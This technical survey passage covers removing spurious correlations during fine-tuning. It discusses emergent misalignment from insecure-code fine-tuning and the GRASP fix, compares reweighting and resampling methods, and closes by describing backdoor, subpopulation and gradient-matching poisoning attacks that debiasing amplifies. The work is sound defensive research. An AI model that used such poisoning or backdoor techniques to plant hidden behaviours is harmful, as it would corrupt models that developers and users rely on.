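A similar problem arises in language models when every example in a fine-tuning dataset has the same unwanted attribute. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how the data was made. The code was generated from instructions to include hidden vulnerabilities, as if written by a malicious programmer, so every example combines the coding task with a malicious persona.

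Their method, GRASP (GRadient projection of Associated Spurious Patterns), looks for the persona in the weight change that fine-tuning produces. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that freezes the original weights and learns a small change, ΔW, to each of many weight matrices. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record ΔW for each matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each ΔW and keep the strongest direction.
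3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the original model, removing that direction from every gradient.

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in the layer's input by adding a pattern u to its output, with strength σ. The parts are in order of strength, and GRASP assumes that the first contains the persona. During the second round of training, it replaces each gradient matrix G with

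G − (u₁ᵀGv₁) × u₁v₁ᵀ

The number in brackets measures how much of the gradient lies along the suspected direction. This step prevents fine-tuning from adding to that direction but keeps what the original model already had there. Activation ablation, the main alternative, removes a direction from the model's internal signals, including any information the original model used legitimately.

AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each component of the gradient, so removing a direction from the gradient does not completely remove it from the update. In one of the smaller models, though, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that little of the suspected direction returned. Its share of the weight change fell from an average of 0.72 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.015 with GRASP.

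### Why the strongest direction might be spurious

To justify treating the strongest direction as spurious, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the wanted task is spread over many directions, and that the persona's average gradient is much larger than the task's. They support the last assumption by arguing that the original model assigns low probability to malicious intent in ordinary coding requests, so it has more to learn about the persona than about the code.

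Under these assumptions, they proved a lower bound on how well the strongest direction matches the persona's, where 1 is a perfect match. With a large dataset, it is approximately

1 − 2 × (task gradient size ÷ persona gradient size) ÷ √(number of task directions)

If the two gradients were equally large and the task used 100 directions, the bound would be 0.8. With four task directions it would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

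Some evidence supports this account of insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that the same code did not cause broad misalignment when the request presented it as educational, which suggests that apparent intent matters. Other researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal signals controls much of emergent misalignment. In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' two other datasets, the strongest part of ΔW was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the next. These ratios show that one direction dominates, but not that it is unwanted.

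### The insecure-code experiment

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions and used a language model to judge whether the answers were misaligned. Because the training data teaches the model to write vulnerable code, they measured performance on the coding task by how often it did so for 1,000 new prompts. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time.

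The experiments compared GRASP with a variant that uses labels to find a different direction to remove from the gradients. The variant finds this direction by comparing the model's activations on answers that a judge labelled aligned or misaligned. The experiments also compared GRASP with two versions of Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which uses labelled concepts to remove directions from the activations during training.

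| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
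| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With GRASP, the model gave no misaligned answers among 800 and kept almost all of its performance on the coding task, though the true rate of misalignment on these questions could still be as high as about 0.4%. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned during the second epoch, perhaps because the model found another way to represent the persona. The model learned the task more slowly with GRASP, which also requires an ordinary fine-tuning run first.

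The model learned to write vulnerable code without the direction, which also suggests that the direction contained little of the wanted skill.

GRASP's advantage was less clear in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning (2.28 out of 5 in both cases). Activation ablation during training left misalignment at 1.3% but gave a higher style score of 2.85. Ablating activations only when the model answered questions reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 questions.

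The last experiment used financial advice from Reddit, in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it only to 0.397. GRASP's financial answers scored 0.99 out of 5 for substance, compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.69 for the original model.

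### When the direction contains the wanted skill

A narrow task can itself dominate the weight change. For example, if someone fine-tunes a model to answer in a particular format, the strongest direction in the weight change may represent that format.

In the extreme case of the two-feature model with no conflicting digits, every gradient has the same direction, with one part shape to two parts colour, so the total weight change has that direction too. Removing that direction removes the entire gradient, and the model learns neither feature. GRASP can help only if the wanted task also produces weight changes in other directions.

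Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the method correctly identifies nothing when its assumptions fail, because the bound becomes uninformative. But the algorithm still returns a strongest direction and removes it. They also suggest inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove it. Deciding this requires some idea of which behaviour is unwanted, even though finding the direction requires no labels.

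## How the methods compare with reweighting and resampling

GRASP removes a direction from the gradient, which reweighting the examples generally cannot do. Several of the other methods only change how much each group counts, so they are forms of reweighting. The theory of reweighting in large networks is therefore also relevant to them, and they should be compared with much simpler ways of balancing groups.

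### Each update as a mix of two groups

A method that only weights the two groups moves the parameters against

(1 − m) × average aligned gradient + m × average conflicting gradient

up to an overall factor that acts like a change of step size. The number m is the effective conflict share, meaning the share of conflicting examples in an ordinary batch that would give the same expected update. Under ERM, m is the conflict share of the data. For GA, the definition of the ratio gives

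m = γa ÷ (γa + b)

where a and b are the current average residuals of the aligned and the conflicting examples.

The table applies this to the 100 coloured digits. The last column uses the earlier memorisation example, with residuals of 0.2 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones.

| Method | What sets m | m at the first step | m after memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | the data | 5% | 5% |
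| Static reweighting, resampling | group sizes | 50% | 50% |
| PGD | an auxiliary model with residuals of 0.09 and 0.79 | 32% | 32% |
| GERNE | c = 0.5 and β = 1.4 | 59% | 59% |
| GA | current residuals, with γ = 1 | 50% | 80% |

Ahn and colleagues set PGD's sampling rates before the final round of training and keep them constant during it. The rates differ even within a group, so PGD weights individual examples rather than whole groups. In expectation, GERNE is resampling with a fixed mix of examples, and only GA changes its mix in response to training.

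### Updates that no weights reproduce

The AND-mask decides separately for each parameter. With only a core weight and a colour weight, its first update on the aligned and conflicting groups is still one that reweighting could produce, since an even mix also cancels the push on colour. A third weight breaks the equivalence. Suppose one conflicting image has a pen mark of size 1, so that the pushes on the core, colour and mark weights add up to

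aligned: (47.5, 95, 0)

conflicting: (2.5, −5, 0.5)

At τ = 1, the masked update is (50, 0, 0), so the model's weights on colour and the mark do not change. A weighting method could keep the model's mark weight at zero only by giving the conflicting group zero weight, and then nothing would cancel the colour gradient from the remaining examples. If every image has its own mark, even 100 separate example weights cannot reproduce the masked update, because any image with a nonzero example weight changes the model's weight on its own mark.

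Fish adds a curvature term, H₁g₂ + H₂g₁, to the sum of the two environments' gradients. In a linear model this term is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so reweighting the examples could reproduce it, though some weights might have to be negative. In a deep network the second derivatives also depend on how the features change with the parameters, so the term can point in a direction that no combination of the current gradients gives.

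### Why fixed weights can lose their effect

The effect of class weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the most extreme weights. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, preserved part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Discarding training examples from one class did change the predictions.

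The coloured digits show why discarding images differs from weighting them. Suppose each of the 100 images has its own pen mark of size 6, which is large enough for the model to memorise the image by putting a small weight on the mark. A linear model can then separate the classes perfectly, and long training with cross-entropy leads to the widest-margin classifier, whatever fixed weights the images are given. Up to scale, that classifier has a core weight of 0.42 and a colour weight of 0.24. Colour has size 2, so it contributes 0.48 and outweighs shape, and the model misclassifies a new green zero whose mark it has never seen. Discarding aligned images until only 5 remain alongside the 5 conflicting ones gives a widest-margin classifier with a colour weight of exactly zero.

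In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues proved that this can happen in a linear model with a core feature, a shortcut feature and many noise features. Their theorem has demanding conditions:

- At most one example in 2,001 conflicts, and there are at least 100 conflicting examples. The training set therefore has more than 200,000 examples.
- The shortcut feature has almost no noise, while the core feature has a noise variance of at least 1.
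- There are enough noise features to memorise any example, and their total variance is small relative to the number of aligned examples.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whether or not the training examples are reweighted. A reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter when data is unlimited, the shortcut is noiseless, and there are no noise features it could use to memorise examples.

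The proof compares how much two classifiers have to memorise. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the conflicting examples, while one that uses the noisy core feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all the examples. Memorising requires larger parameters, and the widest-margin classifier is the one that separates the data with the smallest parameters. Removing aligned examples leaves the core-feature classifier with fewer examples to memorise, so it needs smaller parameters. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) also analyses widest-margin classifiers, and proves that cutting all groups to the same size can lower the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

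### Weights that change during training

These results concern fixed weights, so they might not apply to GA. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any method that gives each example a weight at each step and trains on the weighted average loss. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also covers weights that the training process optimises.

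The simplest result of Zhai and colleagues is for linear models with squared loss. If the training inputs are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero, the model converges to a solution that depends on the inputs, the labels and the starting point, but not on the example weights, however they change during training. This is because every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and only one model that such updates can reach from a given starting point fits all the labels exactly. The same argument applies to Fish in a linear model, but not to the AND-mask, whose updates are not weighted sums of the inputs.

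The other results need more conditions.

| Model and loss | Condition on the weights | Other main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | none | training error goes to zero | same solution as ERM |
| Very wide network, squared loss | each converges to a positive constant | small step size, a particular random start | predictions approach those of ERM as width grows |
| Linear, logistic loss | none fades to zero | training error goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges | widest-margin classifier |
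| Very wide network, logistic loss | each converges to a positive constant | L2 penalty too weak to prevent a close fit | same class as a widest-margin model wherever that model's margin is large enough |

Zhai and colleagues could not extend the logistic result to wide networks trained without a penalty, because the parameters then grow without limit and the linear approximation behind the proof breaks down. They also showed that, for squared loss, a penalty substantially changes the model's predictions only if it keeps the model from fitting the training data closely. If the training error still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε.

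PGD's sampling rates are constant and positive, and so are GERNE's group weights while β stays within its limits. A linear model trained with either method would therefore converge to the same classifier as one trained with ERM from the same starting point. The benefit of these methods has to come from stopping training before convergence, from regularisation, or from features that a linear model cannot learn.

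In the pen-mark model, GA with γ = 1 reaches a classifier that ignores colour, while static reweighting drifts to one that relies on it. Under GA, the two groups' gradients for the colour weight cancel at every step, so that weight stays at zero. Each step changes the core weight by 2 units, each aligned mark's weight by 0.06 and each conflicting mark's weight by 1.2. The margin on conflicting training images therefore grows almost four times as fast as the margin on aligned ones (9.2 against 2.4 per step), and the conflicting residuals shrink much faster. As a result, r tends to zero and the weight on aligned images vanishes, which violates the condition for the logistic result.

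That calculation assumes full batches and images that differ only in their marks, so its result may not hold for a deep network. But it does show that the theorems give no reason to expect GA to reach the same solution as ERM. The theorems also don't cover the networks in which Zhao and colleagues found GA more stable than reweighting, because those networks have ordinary widths and train with cross-entropy and Adam.

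Zhai and colleagues suggest using more data, better pretraining or a different loss to overcome the limits of reweighting. One such loss divides each group's logits by a group-specific constant, which changes the classifier's final margins. In their linear setting, adding a constant to the logits, as logit correction does, changes the path of training but not the final margins.

### Resampling is less noisy than reweighting

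Reweighting and resampling have the same expected gradient but different noise. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two when each update uses one random example. If a group makes up a fraction f of the data and should count as a fraction a, reweighting multiplies its gradients by a/f. The group then contributes a²/f times its squared gradient length to the average squared update, compared with a times its squared gradient length under resampling.

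For the coloured digits with an even target mix, the weights are 0.53 for aligned images and 10 for conflicting ones. If all gradients have the same length, the average squared update is 5.3 times as large under reweighting as under resampling. Most updates under reweighting are small, but the occasional conflicting image causes a very large one.

An and colleagues also worked out when training stays near the right solution in a toy problem, in which each group has its own minimum of a single parameter. Their conditions simplify to

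resampling: step size ≤ 2

reweighting: step size ≤ 2 × f ÷ a

For a group that makes up 5% of the data and should count as half, the limit is 0.2, ten times lower. Zhao and colleagues' static reweighting keeps conflicting examples at weight 1 and reduces the weight of aligned ones to 1/19. This keeps the ratio between the two weights the same but divides both by ten. With plain gradient steps, dividing the weights by ten has the same effect as dividing the step size by ten.

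On bank marketing data, where about one client in nine subscribed to a deposit, resampling ranked clients better (0.952, where 1 is a perfect ranking) than reweighting (0.931) or ordinary training (0.928). Resampling also predicted house prices with less error than reweighting. These tests involve imbalanced data without a known shortcut, so they support the argument about noise but don't measure debiasing.

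GA weights the loss, so it has the same noise as reweighting, including noise from batches that contain no conflicting images. One could instead draw balanced batches and use GA's ratio only to correct for residuals drifting apart, which resampling alone would not prevent.

### How far simple balancing gets

The theory favours subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. This discards most of Waterbirds, keeping 224 of 4,795 images because the smallest group has only 56. On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the images, but Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all the images. The average errors were almost equal (11.1% and 11.3%).

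Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and chose settings and stopping epochs by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data, with group distributionally robust optimisation abbreviated as Group DRO.

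| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Resampling classes | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling classes | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Resampling groups | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
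| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Among the methods that use group labels, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI, where group DRO led by more than eight points. On the other three datasets, subsampling groups averaged 82.2% and group DRO averaged 81.3%. Subsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

In this comparison, ordinary training reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Careful selection of settings and epochs probably accounts for much of the gap. A new method can therefore look better than the baseline just because it was tuned more.

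Idrissi and colleagues also tested a linear model with 1,200 noise features. The model learned the core feature with either resampling or subsampling, but with resampling its accuracy fell as training continued, so it needed careful early stopping. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it stays stable in long training runs.

Zhao and colleagues don't compare GA with resampling or subsampling, which is an important omission. GA may outperform subsampling when conflicting images are very rare. On the ten-colour MNIST with 300 conflicting images, an evenly mixed subset would contain only about 333 images, while GA can learn from all 60,000.

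### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, which is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of group losses under the least favourable weights. In practice, it multiplies each group's weight at every step by

exp(ν × group loss)

and rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant ν sets how fast they change.

Group DRO and GA both change group weights during training, but in opposite directions. After memorisation, the average loss is about 0.22 on aligned digits and 0.05 on conflicting ones. Group DRO then shifts weight towards the aligned group, which increases the model's reliance on colour, while GA shifts it towards the conflicting group. When a model already relies on colour, with residuals of 0.09 on aligned digits and 0.79 on conflicting ones, group DRO raises the weight of the conflicting group and reduces the colour weight. GA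 with γ = 1 lowers m to 10%, so the two groups' effects on the colour weight cancel and it does not change. GA is thus better suited to preventing a shortcut than to undoing one, which fits its weaker results after a first phase of training on aligned images.

Group DRO has trouble with memorisation for this reason. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that it improved worst-group error in strongly regularised networks, but not in standard ones that reach zero training error. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) raise the further problem that a few examples may not represent their group well. This problem applies equally to GA and every other weighting method. To address it, they let each group's distribution shift by a distance proportional to 1/√(group size) and train against the worst such shift.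 The distribution of the 5 conflicting digits could then shift 4.4 times as far as that of the 95 aligned ones.

Last-layer retraining, or DFR, was a strong baseline in the GERNE comparisons. It keeps the features learned in ordinary training and retrains only the final layer on balanced data. This takes little compute, and a single layer has fewer parameters for memorising examples. It works if ordinary training has already produced usable features for shape, even though the original last layer mostly used colour.

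### What an independent study tested

Delzer and Bender published their reproducibility study in April 2026. They chose difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation set. They compared five methods:

- group DRO, which they applied to an already biased network instead of training from the start;
- DFR;
- P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from a network's internal signals;
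- RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to that direction;
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds altered versions of training images.

The last three methods use techniques for explaining a network's decisions, and they generally did better than group DRO and DFR. CFKD improved generalisation most consistently and is the only one of the five that adds new training examples, which reweighting cannot do. The other four need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran them with both true labels and labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

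The study did not include GA, PGD, GERNE, the AND-mask or Fish. The most similar method it tested was RR-ClArC, but the gradient RR-ClArC uses measures how the output changes with the network's internal signals, not how the loss changes with the parameters. Idrissi and colleagues did not test any of the five either, and most were too recent to include. The evidence that GA, PGD and GERNE beat simpler methods therefore comes from their own developers.

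### What each method needs

The next table lists what the main methods add to ordinary training. A "pass" is one forward and backward computation on a batch, and "labels" are bias labels for the training data. The last column leaves out ordinary settings such as the learning rate.

| Method | Labels | Environments | Extra models | Passes per step | Added settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static reweighting | yes | no | none | 1 | γ |
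| Resampling, subsampling | yes | no | none | 1 | none |
| Group DRO | yes | no | none | 1 | ν |
| Last-layer retraining | for a small balanced set | no | none, but a second training stage | 1 | those of the second stage |
| GA | yes, or estimates from ECS | no | two with ECS | 1 | γ; with ECS also η and a score threshold |
| PGD | no | no | one, which the final model continues from | 1, plus one sweep to score the data | α |
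| GERNE | yes, or pseudo-groups | no | one with pseudo-groups | 2 | c and β; with pseudo-groups also t |
| AND-mask | no | yes | none | 1 per environment | τ |
| Fish | no | yes | a temporary copy | 1 per sampled environment in each round | inner step size and ε |
| Spectral decoupling | no | no | none | 1 | λ |
| IPG | no, but pairs of inputs | no | none | 2 | τ, α and a minimum distance between classes |

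## Several biases, wrong labels and tuning without bias labels

Most of the experiments so far used datasets with one shortcut, correct labels and some data for checking performance where the shortcut fails. A real dataset may have several shortcuts, wrong labels and no such data. Or it may have no harmful shortcut, in which case there is nothing for a debiasing method to fix.

### Two shortcuts at once

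When a dataset has two biases, an example can agree with one shortcut and conflict with the other. Multi-Color MNIST has one colour on the left of each image and another on the right, and both correlate with the digit. The left colour conflicts with the digit in 1% of images, and the right colour in 5%. If these conflicts occur independently, 94% of the images agree with both shortcuts and 0.05% conflict with both.

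Sorting these images into one aligned group and one conflicting group leaves at least one shortcut in place. In a two-class version, all residuals are equal at the first step, so the update to a colour weight is proportional to the share of training weight on images where that colour matches the label, minus the share on images where it does not.

| How the method divides the images | Push on left colour | Push on right colour |
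|---|---|---|
| no groups (ERM) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| left colour conflicts, balanced against the rest | 0 | 0.90 |
| either colour conflicts, balanced against the rest | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| all four combinations weighted equally | 0 | 0 |

Balancing on the left colour does not reduce the right-colour bias, because 95% of the images with an unusual left colour have the usual right one. Balancing on whether either colour is unusual mostly removes the right-colour bias, because most images with at least one unusual colour have the usual left one.

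Zhao and colleagues tested GA with ECS on this dataset without changing the method. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, later tested ordinary training and several methods that use bias labels. The table combines results from both studies. DebiAN is a 2022 method for discovering unknown biases.

| Method | Bias labels | Neither conflicts | Right conflicts | Left conflicts | Both conflict | Average |
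|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 100.0 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 20.8 | 74.2 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| DebiAN | no | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| GA with ECS | no | 100.0 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 24.3 | 77.5 |
| Static reweighting | yes | 100.0 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| Resampling | yes | 99.4 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 42.0 | 78.1 |
| Group DRO | yes | 98.0 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 52.3 | 78.7 |
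| Multi-objective balancing | yes | 99.7 | 90.4 | 81.8 | 48.1 | 80.0 |

Learning from Failure replaced the left-colour shortcut with the right-colour one. It was almost always right when only the left colour conflicted and almost always wrong when only the right one did, as one would expect from the second row of the previous table. GA with ECS showed a milder form of this pattern. Compared with ordinary training, it gained 17 points where only the left colour conflicted and lost 7 where only the right one did.

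Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method can handle several biases, but they did not include ordinary training in this comparison. Compared with the figures from Kim and colleagues, GA with ECS is only about three points better on average and four points better where both colours conflict. It still correctly classifies only 24.3% of the images for which neither shortcut works.

### Seven shortcuts at once

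Ahn and colleagues built a harder dataset, Multi-bias MNIST. Each image contains a digit, a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, each in its own colour. The digit is the label, and the other seven attributes each correlate with it independently. Ahn and colleagues made each attribute conflict with the label in 10% to 30% of images, because images that conflict on all seven would otherwise be too rare. Even at 10%, only one image in ten million would conflict on all seven.

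| Conflict share per attribute | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Feature augmentation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.2 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 61.4 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 89.1 |
| 30% | 87.6 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.8 |

PGD's lead is very large at the two lower shares, but at 30% it is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs. About half of the test images conflict with all seven attributes, so a model must classify some of those correctly to score 61.4%.

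PGD may succeed partly because it never sorts images into two groups. An image that conflicts with five shortcuts can have a larger gradient than one that conflicts with two, and PGD then samples it more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because Learning from Failure also gives each image its own weight and did worse than ordinary training at the 10% share. PGD also relies heavily on data augmentation and generalised cross-entropy, and without either, its accuracy at that share was 40.6%.

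### Balancing groups by multi-objective optimisation

Kim and colleagues use bias labels to form one group for each pattern of agreement and conflict, which gives 2^D groups for D biases. Every group contains all the classes, so a model can perform the full classification task within each group, but no shortcut works in all of them.

The method treats each group's loss as a separate objective and gives it a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The model's parameters minimise the weighted sum of the losses. Every few steps, the method also updates the weights to reduce

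weighted sum of group losses + λ × ‖weighted sum of group gradients‖²

The second term comes from multi-objective optimisation. A model is Pareto stationary when some weighted average of the group gradients is zero, which means no small step can improve every group at once. The multiplier λ starts at zero and can only grow, so this term has more influence later in training.

The gradient term behaves much like GA in the two-feature model. At the first step, the average pushes on the core and colour weights are (0.5, 1) for aligned digits and (0.5, −1) for conflicting ones. The shortest weighted average of these two vectors gives each group half the weight. In the memorisation example, the pushes have shrunk to (0.2, 0.4) and (0.05, −0.1), and the shortest average gives the conflicting group 84% of the weight, compared with 80% under GA.

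The loss term also moves weight towards the group with the lowest training loss, the reverse of group DRO. Kim and colleagues argue that this helps because the network memorises the smallest group first, so the group with the lowest training loss has the highest test error. This is an empirical pattern and may not hold on every dataset.

Kim and colleagues built MultiCelebA from the CelebA faces to test the method on photographs. The label is whether a person has high cheekbones, and the biases are gender and age. Most training images with high cheekbones show young women, and most of the others show older men. Each bias has a conflict share of 4.7%, and only 150 of about 67,000 images conflict with both.

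| Method | Neither conflicts | Age conflicts | Gender conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 |
| DFR | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| Group DRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Resampling | 79.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| LISA | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
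| Subsampling | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| Static reweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Multi-objective balancing | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

Simple balancing again does well, and static reweighting beats group DRO where both biases conflict. Kim and colleagues found that group DRO reduced the weight of the smallest groups during training because those groups had low losses, while their own method increased it. DFR did well on Waterbirds but fails here, and Kim and colleagues suggest that features from ordinary training are not good enough when there are several biases.

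Kim and colleagues' ablations show that the gradient term is responsible for most of the improvement. With equal, fixed group weights, the average over the four groups was 79.2%. Using only the loss term lowered it to 77.3%, using only the gradient term raised it to 82.3%, and using both gave 82.9%. The improvement also depended on the grouping, since the average fell back to 79.2% when they grouped images in the usual way, by class and bias attributes.

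The method does not protect against biases for which it has no labels. Kim and colleagues trained with labels for gender and age, then also split the test images by whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Accuracy on images where all three attributes conflicted was 70.0%, compared with 63.4% for static reweighting. When they added smiling as a fourth attribute, accuracy fell to 43.1%, compared with 29.6% for group DRO.

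### Wrong labels look like conflicting examples

Detection methods look for training examples to whose labels a biased model assigns low probability, but it assigns low probability to wrong labels too. After one training step in the two-feature model, the core weight is 0.5 and the colour weight is 0.9. If we ignore the small effect of wrong labels on that step, the residuals are as follows.

| Image | Given label | Residual |
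|---|---|---|
| red zero | zero | 0.09 |
| green zero | zero | 0.79 |
| red zero | one | 0.91 |
| green zero | one | 0.21 |

The mislabelled red zero has the highest residual because both its shape and its colour contradict the label. ECS would flag it at the usual threshold of 0.8. The mislabelled green zero passes as an aligned image because its colour fits the wrong label.

A correctly labelled green zero pushes the model towards shape and away from colour, but a red zero labelled "one" pushes it away from both. Suppose two of the 95 red zeros and green ones are mislabelled, and GA with γ = 1 balances these two and the five conflicting images against the other 93. The pushes on the colour weight still cancel at the first step, but the push on the core weight is 29% smaller than with correct labels. Under ordinary training, the same two errors would reduce it by only 4%.

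If the flagged images include as many mislabelled images as truly bias-conflicting ones, the push towards shape is halved. In a dataset where 0.5% of images conflict with the bias, a label error rate of about 0.5% would be enough to cause this. Ahn and colleagues assume that the training data contains no wrong labels and leave noisy labels to future work.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can exploit this confusion by adding *poisoned* examples, which teach a model an error the attacker has chosen. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Just Train Twice and GEORGE, two methods that find rare groups without bias labels. GEORGE clusters a trained network's features within each class and then applies group DRO to the clusters.

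They used three attacks:

- A backdoor attack adds wrongly labelled images with a small white square, so that the model later misclassifies any image with that square.
- A subpopulation attack adds wrongly labelled images from one group to lower accuracy on that group.
- Gradient matching makes slight changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies a few chosen test images.

The poisoned images made up 2% of the training data for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the other attacks. To isolate the effect of amplification, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran each method with the poisoned images removed from the flagged set, so these images stayed in the training data but received no extra weight. In the table, "rarest group" means waterbirds on land or blond men.

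| Method, dataset and attack | Poisoned images flagged | Rarest group flagged | Attack success, normal method | Attack success, poison not amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 31.4 | 0.8 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 100.0 | 96.2 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 0.3 |
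| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | 15.8 | 0.4 |

Both methods flagged the poisoned images slightly more often than they flagged the rarest group. Four of the five attacks almost completely failed without amplification. The gradient-matching result is less certain because it depends on only five target images per run.

Someone who tunes Just Train Twice by worst-group accuracy may not notice the attack. With the backdoor on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% when the method amplified the poisoned images and 79.2% when it did not.

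The subpopulation attack is the closest of the three to ordinary label noise. On CelebA, Just Train Twice kept its worst-group accuracy at about 83% when poisoned images made up 0.5% of the data. At 2%, it fell to 48.2%, barely above the 45.6% achieved by ordinary training.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a loss-based score cannot separate the two kinds of example. Their theorem covers poisoned images that an attacker makes by flipping the labels of the group the model classifies most confidently. If the scores vary little within each group, these images will very probably have a higher loss than the rare but correctly labelled ones. This condition is strict, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. For the digits above, where the average probabilities of the given label are 0.09 and 0.21, the theorem guarantees 90% confidence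 only if the standard deviation within each group is below about 0.014.

The reverse problem affects defences against poisoning. EPIc, a defence that removes examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples, also removed most of the rarest group. On a 10% sample of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing rare groups. Combining the defence with a group-robustness method did not solve the problem, because a strict defence discarded the rare examples and a lenient one left enough poison for the group-robustness method to amplify.

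The study did not include GA, PGD or GERNE. All three use scores based on how little probability a biased model assigns to the given label, so they probably share this weakness when they run without bias labels.

### Data without a harmful shortcut

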